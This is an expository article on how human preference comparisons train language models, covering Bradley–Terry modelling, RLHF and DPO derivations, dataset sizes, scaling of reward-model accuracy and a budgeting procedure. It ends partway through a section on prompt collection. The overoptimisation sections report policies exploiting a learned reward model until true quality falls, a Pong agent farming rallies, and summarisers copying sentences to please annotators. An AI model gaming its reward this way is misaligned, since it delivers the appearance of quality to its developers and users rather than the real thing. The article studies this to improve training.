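# The cost and scarcity of human preference data in AI alignment

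## Pairwise preferences and the two ways of training on them

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit its users, and much of this later training uses human judgements of which of two answers is better. Each judgement is recorded as a *comparison*, or preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. The preferred response is called *chosen* and the other is called *rejected*.

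Developers use comparisons in two main ways. In *reward-model reinforcement learning* (reward-model RL), usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the literature, they train one model to predict people's judgements and then train the language model to get high scores from it. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate scoring model. Both methods make the same assumption about human choice and, in theory, pursue the same goal. They differ in how much training they get from each human label, and so in what a project has to buy.

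### What a comparison records

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on these methods, gives about the smallest possible example of a comparison. Asked for the capital of France, response A says "Paris." and response B says "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator marks B as better. The stored comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's mark.

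The label doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response or by how much, and an annotator who likes brevity might well have picked A instead. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Real tasks are harder to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old who is about to go to the beach on his first date and wants tips. One model's summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another's mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. To choose between them, an annotator has to read the post, check both summaries against it, and decide how much the extra detail is worth.

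Annotators could instead give each response a score, but different people score the same response differently, and one person's scoring can drift over an afternoon. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions with absolute numbers, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons may help even when the scores are perfect. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true score of every clip of behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither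 was consistently better.

Annotators could also write the ideal response themselves, but people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Demonstrating a backflip by controlling the robot's joints by hand would be much harder. Stiennon and colleagues describe a further problem with text: a model that learns by imitating human-written examples gets no signal that inventing a fact is a worse error than picking a different synonym. A comparison can provide that signal, but it contains at most one bit of information, so the case for comparisons depends on that bit being cheap to collect and fairly reliable.

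### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from comparisons, developers need an assumption that connects them to some underlying quality. Nearly all of them use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

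Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the chance that $y_1$ is preferred is 50%. If $y_1$'s reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, rising to about 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the odds of a win.

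This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so rewards have no natural zero. We can estimate the size of the difference only when annotators disagree. If 73 out of 100 pick B, the difference is about 1, but if all 100 do, we can conclude only that it is large. Some disagreement between annotators therefore reflects how close two responses are, although in practice it is mixed with error.

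Lambert's lecture lists ways the model oversimplifies people's preferences: they shift with time and framing, and they have many dimensions that the formula reduces to one number. They can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. When the gap between two rewards is wide, the formula predicts almost no mistakes. A gap of 6 implies an error about once in 400 judgements, but a tired annotator will make more. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

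### Reward-model reinforcement learning

The first stage of reward-model RL is to fit a *reward model*, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

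$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the set. The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label the annotator gave, so minimising the loss makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

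Annotators don't have to judge each pair separately. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, so they are worth less than 36 pairs from different prompts. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed the problem.

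The second stage trains the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$. This is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

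The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second keeps the policy close to the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. For a sense of scale, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ for the divergence from sampling $n$ responses and keeping the best, which gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

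Because text consists of discrete tokens, gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, so developers use reinforcement learning. The early language-model papers all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the policy, collects their scores, and raises the probability of those that scored well.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the second stage can be solved analytically and the solution substituted into the first. The derivation takes four steps.

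1. For any reward $r$, the objective above equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy, where
$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
A divergence is never below zero, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It is the reference policy with high-reward responses weighted up. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response.

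2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives
$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels, and the one quantity nobody could compute is gone.

4. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of policies alone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$, and again making the observed labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:
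$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\Big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big).$$

This is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. The policy serves as its own reward model. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. With $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward gap of 1 between two responses means the odds between them have shifted by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Over a hundred tokens, that is only about 10% per token.

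Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss constrains only the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, if the rejected one's probability drops further.

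As the derivation suggests, the two methods are interchangeable under ideal conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that both reach the optimal policy given unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent the true reward and the best policy. Real projects have neither, so which method does better depends on the data and the models.

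In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2019, using GPT-2, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser whose output people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. In 2022 InstructGPT applied the method to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers, and annotators preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. DPO was published in 2023.

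### How far one label stretches

For someone paying for labels, the main difference between the methods is that a trained reward model can score any number of new responses after labelling ends, using only computation. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million generated responses per run. For the writing-style tasks, the reward model that scored those responses had learned from 5,000 human judgements, so it produced 400 scores for each human judgement. A reward model also allows training on prompts without labels. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts for which Ouyang and colleagues had collected no human labels.

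Plain DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO also used unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO did not. But DPO avoids the reinforcement learning stage, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser of Stiennon and colleagues. In a variant called online DPO, the current policy writes new pairs, which a person or a model must then label.

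The 400-to-1 ratio slightly overstates the benefit of reward models, however, because a reward model's score for a new response extrapolates from old judgements and adds no new human opinion. The extrapolation becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the responses that people judged.

### Overoptimisation and on-policy data

*Overoptimisation* means raising the reward model's score so far that true quality levels off or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

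Mapping the whole curve with human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set-up. The curve rises, peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$, and then descends while the small reward model's own score keeps climbing. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Strengthening the KL penalty, perhaps surprisingly, did not raise the curve: it acted like stopping earlier on the same one. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

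DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and its relatives when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. The limit seems to come from the data more than from the algorithm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on improvement over the reference policy that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from that policy. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, only more comparisons raise the ceiling. Their experiments closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

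It matters which responses people judge, as well as how many. *On-policy data* are comparisons between responses written by the current policy or a recent version of it. These comparisons test the reward model on the kind of text it will have to score. In reinforcement learning generally, the term refers only to data from the very latest version, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it loosely, for data from the current family of models.

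How much this helps varies with the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies whose reward models received fresh labels throughout training with policies whose reward models were trained only on labeled responses from the original model. On Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks, they found no real difference. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, an agent learning the video game Pong from labels gathered only at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

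DPO has the same problem in another form. Its preference pairs should come from the reference policy, so they are on-policy when training starts and become more off-policy as the model is updated. If the pairs come from a public dataset of another model's responses, they are off-policy from the start. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

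### Three kinds of shortage

When developers complain that preference data are scarce, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

The most obvious constraint is money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels on short video clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Judging text is slower. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of annotators' time to build their training set, and they spent much of their own time keeping the quality up. Where money is the constraint, cheaper labels or fewer of them will help.

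A project may instead lack qualified judges. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred the results to human-written summaries. One likely reason is that some annotators checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Paying the same people for twice as many labels would have reinforced the copying. Qualified judges become harder to find as models take on work that few people can assess, and a larger budget then helps only if it pays for someone who can tell which answer is right.

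Information about what the current model does remains scarce. Even a million careful expert comparisons don't supply it if every pair came from a model whose mistakes the current one no longer makes. Developers also can't collect on-policy comparisons ahead of time. Annotators can judge only what the policy has already written, so labelling has to alternate with training.

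## How many comparisons are needed

Developers have no agreed rule for how many comparisons to buy. Some reward models have led public benchmarks after training on fewer than 40,000 comparisons, and others after training on 26 million. That spread comes partly from real differences between projects and partly from counting different things.

### Prompts, comparisons and labels

The size of a preference dataset can mean the number of prompts, comparisons or labels. These numbers are equal only if each prompt has one pair of responses and each pair has one annotator, which isn't true of many projects.

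Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,207 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each, which produced between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The number of independent judgements was much smaller. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 unrelated comparisons could carry.

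*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at every turn. They were asked for the more helpful response in 118,000 comparisons and the more harmful one in 44,000. A typical conversation produced four comparisons, so there were only about 40,000 conversations.

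Labels outnumber comparisons when several people judge the same pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each one, and the team kept the three labels that agreed best, for a total of about 121,000 labels. The team also threw out comparisons on which even those three labels were far apart. Anyone budgeting for a similar dataset would therefore need to allow for at least three judgements for each comparison in the final count.

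Published totals can also obscure who did the judging. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, lists 2.9 million comparisons as human preference data. Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 of them. Most of the rest came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 33,139 came from a dataset with "synthetic" in its name. UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, has four responses to each prompt, and its size depends on how users pair them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 61,135 pairs, while *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extracts about 100,000. *WorldPM* calls UltraFeedback a human preference dataset, but GPT-4 supplied its labels.

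Some recent methods use no annotators. *EngGPT2* (2026) paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one to obtain about a billion tokens of preference data.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reward-model training set (2022) | Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 prompts; 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons | OpenAI's contractors |
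| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 comparisons in roughly 40,000 conversations | Crowdworkers |
| Llama 2, Meta's own data (2023) | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators following Meta's guidelines |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | 61,135 comparisons | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 comparisons; about 121,000 labels kept | More than 6,400 annotators, including subject specialists |
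| WorldPM (2025) | Wang and colleagues | About 15 million comparisons | Votes by StackExchange users |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | *EngGPT2* | About 1 billion tokens | Nobody: developers paired a large model's outputs with a small one's |

Other open recipes vary just as widely. The preference set for the Olmo models has 259,922 pairs. Several of the sources for the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) contributed between a few hundred and 5,000 pairs each. In *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, people and AI systems together narrowed a pool of 40 million pairs to the 26 million mentioned above.

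For a fixed number of comparisons, it is probably better to have more prompts than more pairs per prompt. Meta chose a simple two-way comparison mainly because it let annotators cover more prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) provides a little direct evidence from a sonnet-writing task. DPO on 65 pairs from 65 new prompts raised a text-overlap score by 0.28 points. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, no version of the model after DPO began was better than the one before it. These results are only suggestive because the differences, the model and the dataset were all tiny.

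### How accuracy grows with data

The usual yardstick is the reward model's accuracy: the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that their accuracy on the helpfulness data roughly followed

$$A\approx 72+1.5\,\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}+0.7\,\ln\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}},$$

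where $A$ is the accuracy in per cent, $D$ the number of comparisons and $P$ the number of parameters. They write the logarithm without a base, and reading it as base 10 would cut every predicted gain by more than half. But elsewhere they put $\log(64)$ at about 4.2, so they mean the natural logarithm, $\ln$. Doubling the data therefore adds $1.5\times0.69$, or about one percentage point, and doubling the model adds about half a point.

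The formula gives a 52-billion-parameter model 71.5% accuracy with 80,000 comparisons and 75% with 800,000. The second figure is an extrapolation, because only about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons were available for the fit. Each further percentage point roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed, and with it the total cost of the data. The formula fits only the helpfulness data. When the team mixed in comparisons about harmful responses, the trend became less regular.

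Other early projects found gains of a similar size. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, the training set had about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by only 0.4. For the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, each doubling added about 1.1 points, up to 65,000 comparisons. Meta's reward models were still improving after training on well over a million comparisons.

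These results date from 2020 to 2023 and come from base models much weaker than today's. A stronger base model may already do much of what earlier models learned from their first comparisons, so these slopes are not a reliable guide for new projects. The shape of the curve has held up better, with equal gains requiring equal multiples of data.

Accuracy figures mean little unless we know how hard the test pairs are. Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen response. The helpfulness reward model agreed with them 80.7% of the time when they called that response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. The overall figure of 63.2% averages over easier and harder pairs, so a test set with more clear-cut pairs would have raised it without any improvement in the model. *Llama 2* argues that the clear-cut pairs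 matter most for the final policy, which seems right, since picking the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does little harm.

### When more data does not help

All the gains above were measured on the same kind of comparisons as the training data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested whether such gains carry over to other kinds of comparisons. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on subsets of different sizes from four public datasets, which had 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, more data again helped. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where they averaged 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. The larger models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

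On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, and SafeRLHF was best for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's data.

Shen and colleagues also flipped labels on purpose and concluded that reward models tolerate 30% to 40% wrong labels with little loss. But with 30% flipped, their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If the best accuracy was 65%, keeping 79% of it means 51%, which is about chance. Even where accuracy held up, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. A project that tracks only accuracy can miss this, so it should also track the loss on held-out comparisons.

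More recently, a reward model trained on only the 8,063 multilingual comparisons in NVIDIA's data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, while the same model trained on the full dataset scored 78.5%. The difference seems to come from how the models respond to style. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy dropped by 24.8 points for the model trained on the English comparisons and by 6.4 points for the multilingual model.

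The multilingual reward model, trained on the 8,063 comparisons, did better on the benchmark but produced the weaker policy when Wang and colleagues used both reward models for training. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests with an AI judge, the policy started at 62.4 and reached 87.0 with the English reward model but only 69.8 with the multilingual one. This seems to conflict with the claim in *Llama 2* that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better policy. Other things may not have been equal, since an AI judge can favor long answers too. Either way, benchmark accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much data to buy.

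In DPO, too, a smaller set of well-chosen pairs can work better than a larger set. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored the pairs in several open DPO datasets and selected from them to build a smaller mixture. Models trained on this mixture did better across a range of benchmarks than models trained on larger individual datasets.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

WorldPM used 15 million comparisons, far more than anyone could pay annotators to make. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, paired answers to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes as the preferred answer. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

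The results depended on the kind of judgement:

- On adversarial tests, where the rejected response is fluent but wrong or off the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code with checkable answers, it depended on the model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.
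- On subjective tests, where the label records what some people or an AI judge liked better, more data soon stopped helping at every size. On some of these tests the loss rose.

One explanation is that subjective tests favor longer answers more than the trained model does. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right 82% of the time when the chosen answer was the longer one and only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more data, it slowly improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so its scores depended less on length. But users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, seem to reward length and formatting, and so does GPT-4 as a judge. A reward model that relies less on length will therefore agree with them less. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for style, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook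 the 7-billion one on most subjective tests. More training data still didn't help, and they did not establish why.

StackExchange votes plausibly contain a lot of information about which answers are correct but not much about what a different group of people would enjoy reading. This fits the team's experiments, which fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, with and without StackExchange training, on ordinary preference datasets. On a test of fluent but wrong answers, the model with StackExchange training and 7,000 comparisons scored 86.6%, while the one with 800,000 comparisons and no StackExchange training scored 83.4%. On Chatbot Arena votes, the model with StackExchange training scored lower, at 64.9% against 66.2%. The preference datasets differed in more than size, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that a project can use existing data for much of what it needs to judge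 correctness, but has to collect preferences from the people it wants to please to judge taste.

Without StackExchange training, going from 7,000 comparisons to 800,000 raised accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes by less than three points, which suggests that taste is hard to predict even with many comparisons.

### A bound on what comparisons can buy

Accuracy is only a means to an end. What a project wants from its comparisons is a better policy, and Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how much better it can get. The rough form of their law, $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, leaves out a quantity that matters a good deal for planning. The full statement is

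$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$\Delta$ is the average gain in true reward over the reference policy. As before, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses. The new quantity, $p$, is the chance that any given response would be a candidate answer to a given prompt. It represents how well comparisons generalise, since a comparison made for one prompt is relevant to all prompts when $p=1$ but only one in a thousand when $p=0.001$.

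In the underlying model, every possible response has a fixed true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve. Someone picks $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards. The policy then receives all the labels and chooses a response to a new prompt. The proof bounds the policy's gain in two ways.

1. *The limit from divergence.* A policy that ignores the labels gets an average reward. For any policy that stays within divergence $K$ of it, a standard inequality from information theory gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. The choice $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side smallest, and it then equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

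2. *The limit from data.* $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best the policy can do is to find the top response among those that people compared and that suit the prompt, of which there are about $2pM$ at most. The highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Allowing for the case where no compared response suits the prompt gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

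Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one applies. The second explains why returns diminish so quickly. The proof treats preference data as a way to search for the best of many random draws, and that search keeps slowing because each new record is harder to beat. The argument does not depend on how developers use the labels, so it covers DPO as well as reward models, although other theory suggests that the two can need different numbers of comparisons to get equally good results.

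Aouad and colleagues show that a method can match the bound up to a constant factor. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair once, and ranks the responses by how often they win. The method still works with noisy labels, but it needs more comparisons for the errors to average out.

Suppose $p=1$ and $K$ is large enough not to affect the bound. With 10,000 comparisons, $\log(20{,}001)$ is 9.90 and the bound is $4.45\sigma$. With 100,000 comparisons, the bound is $4.94\sigma$, which is 11% higher. Another tenfold increase, to a million, raises it by 9%.

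Those figures are sensitive to $p$. If $p=0.001$, the bound rises from $2.47\sigma$ at 10,000 comparisons to $3.26\sigma$ at 100,000, an increase of 32%. So a project whose prompts have little in common gains less from its first comparisons and more from later ones. Nobody has measured $p$ for a real dataset, and it is a stylised quantity that may not be measurable.

The KL divergence $K$ can also be the limiting factor. Picking the best of 16 responses corresponds to a $K$ of about 1.8, and with $p=1$ the bound then stops rising after three comparisons. A real reward model would keep improving long after that, because it uses its data far less efficiently than the ideal policy in the proof. Still, this limit gives a team with a tight KL penalty less reason to keep buying labels.

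#### The experiment

To test the law, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. Then they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

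The researchers had each trained model pick the best of $N$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, for values of $N$ up to 8,192. They recorded the highest true reward the model's picks reached at any $N$, so each result reflects the best amount of optimisation for that amount of data. They then fitted several curves to the results.

For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. For the two larger models with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ also fit better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin. When the judge's labels were instead random in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which changed about a third of them, the fit was somewhat looser, explaining 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, and $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest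 model.

The experiment is strong evidence against anything like steady or square-root growth. It is weaker evidence for the exact form, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ look nearly the same over this range. The difference hardly matters for planning, since both imply that each doubling of $M$ adds about as much as the one before, or a little less.

A real project could behave differently, mainly because these labels came from a model instead of people. They all followed one consistent scale, and even the noisy ones varied around it in a known way. The theory also assumes that each response has one true reward. No such reward exists if half the users want short answers and the other half want long ones. The WorldPM results show how much a reward model's gains can depend on whose preferences are in the test.

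The set-up also differs from the way people usually collect data. The largest training set had only 1,000 prompts, each with 300 pairs. The researchers added data by adding prompts, so the results don't show whether more prompts or more pairs per prompt would help more. They selected among responses or reweighted them, but did not train a policy. The bound applies to comparisons chosen in advance, so it doesn't yet cover data collected as Anthropic and Meta did, in roughly weekly rounds with improved models writing the later responses.

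### Estimating the number for a particular project

The slope depends on the task, the model and the annotators, so the practical approach is to measure it. The following procedure combines the methods above with ordinary statistics.

1. **Set aside a test set first.** It should contain human labels on the prompts that the policy will face and on responses from the current policy. Split by prompt or by conversation, because comparisons from one conversation share most of their text and would leak from training into the test. The set has to be larger than people tend to expect. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is more than a typical doubling gains. Testing every reward model on the same comparisons helps: if two models disagree on a tenth of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point with 1,000 comparisons and 0.45 with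 5,000. Meta held out 1,000 from every weekly batch and pooled them, which builds up a large test set without a large initial outlay.

2. **Collect a pilot.** A few thousand comparisons are enough to begin with, preferably one per prompt.

3. **Train on nested subsets.** Train reward models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the pilot, repeat each run with different random seeds, and fit accuracy $=a+b\log D$. Do the same for the held-out loss. Shen and colleagues recommend a simpler version for anyone who publishes a dataset, which is to report how much the full set gains over 10% to 25% of it.

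4. **Extrapolate, but not far.** Suppose accuracy is 62% with 2,000 comparisons, 63.5% with 4,000 and 65% with 8,000. At 1.5 points per doubling, reaching 70% takes 3.3 more doublings, or about 81,000 comparisons. If the true slope is 1.8 points, 55,000 will do. If it is 1.2, the project needs 144,000. A pilot can't usually tell these apart, so it makes sense to commit to one doubling at a time and refit after each. The straight-line fit also has no ceiling, whereas disagreement among annotators puts one on real accuracy.

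5. **Check the policy.** Train one policy with half the data and another with all of it, and ask people which one's responses they prefer. NVIDIA's results show why this step is worth the money. With 1,000 judgements the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 points, so a true win rate of 55% will probably show up and one of 51% will not.

6. **Decide whether to buy the next doubling.** Its price is roughly everything spent on labels so far, and its likely benefit is the gain from the last one. If people can't tell the half-data policy from the full-data policy, more of the same comparisons are unlikely to be worth it. Before stopping, test the reward model on fresh responses from the newest policy. If it does much worse on those than on the older test set, the project should replace old comparisons with new ones before it thinks about a larger total.

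## Collecting comparisons, from prompt to label

Two projects can each buy 10,000 comparisons and end up with very different data, depending on how they choose prompts, generate responses, write instructions, find and train annotators, design the labeling interface, and discard bad labels. Teams usually repeat most of these steps a week later with a newer model.

### Prompts and responses

Prompts can come from annotators or from users. A new project usually has no users, so annotators write the first ones. OpenAI started InstructGPT this way because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. It asked its contractors to write any task they liked, instructions with worked examples, and prompts based on what people applying for access said they wanted to do. Once an early version was running, OpenAI drew on customers' own prompts, which made up 80% of the reward model's training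 prompts.

User prompts show what people ask for, but they need more cleaning. OpenAI removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with long shared openings, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, filtered out personal details, and kept each user's prompts entirely in either the training or the test data.

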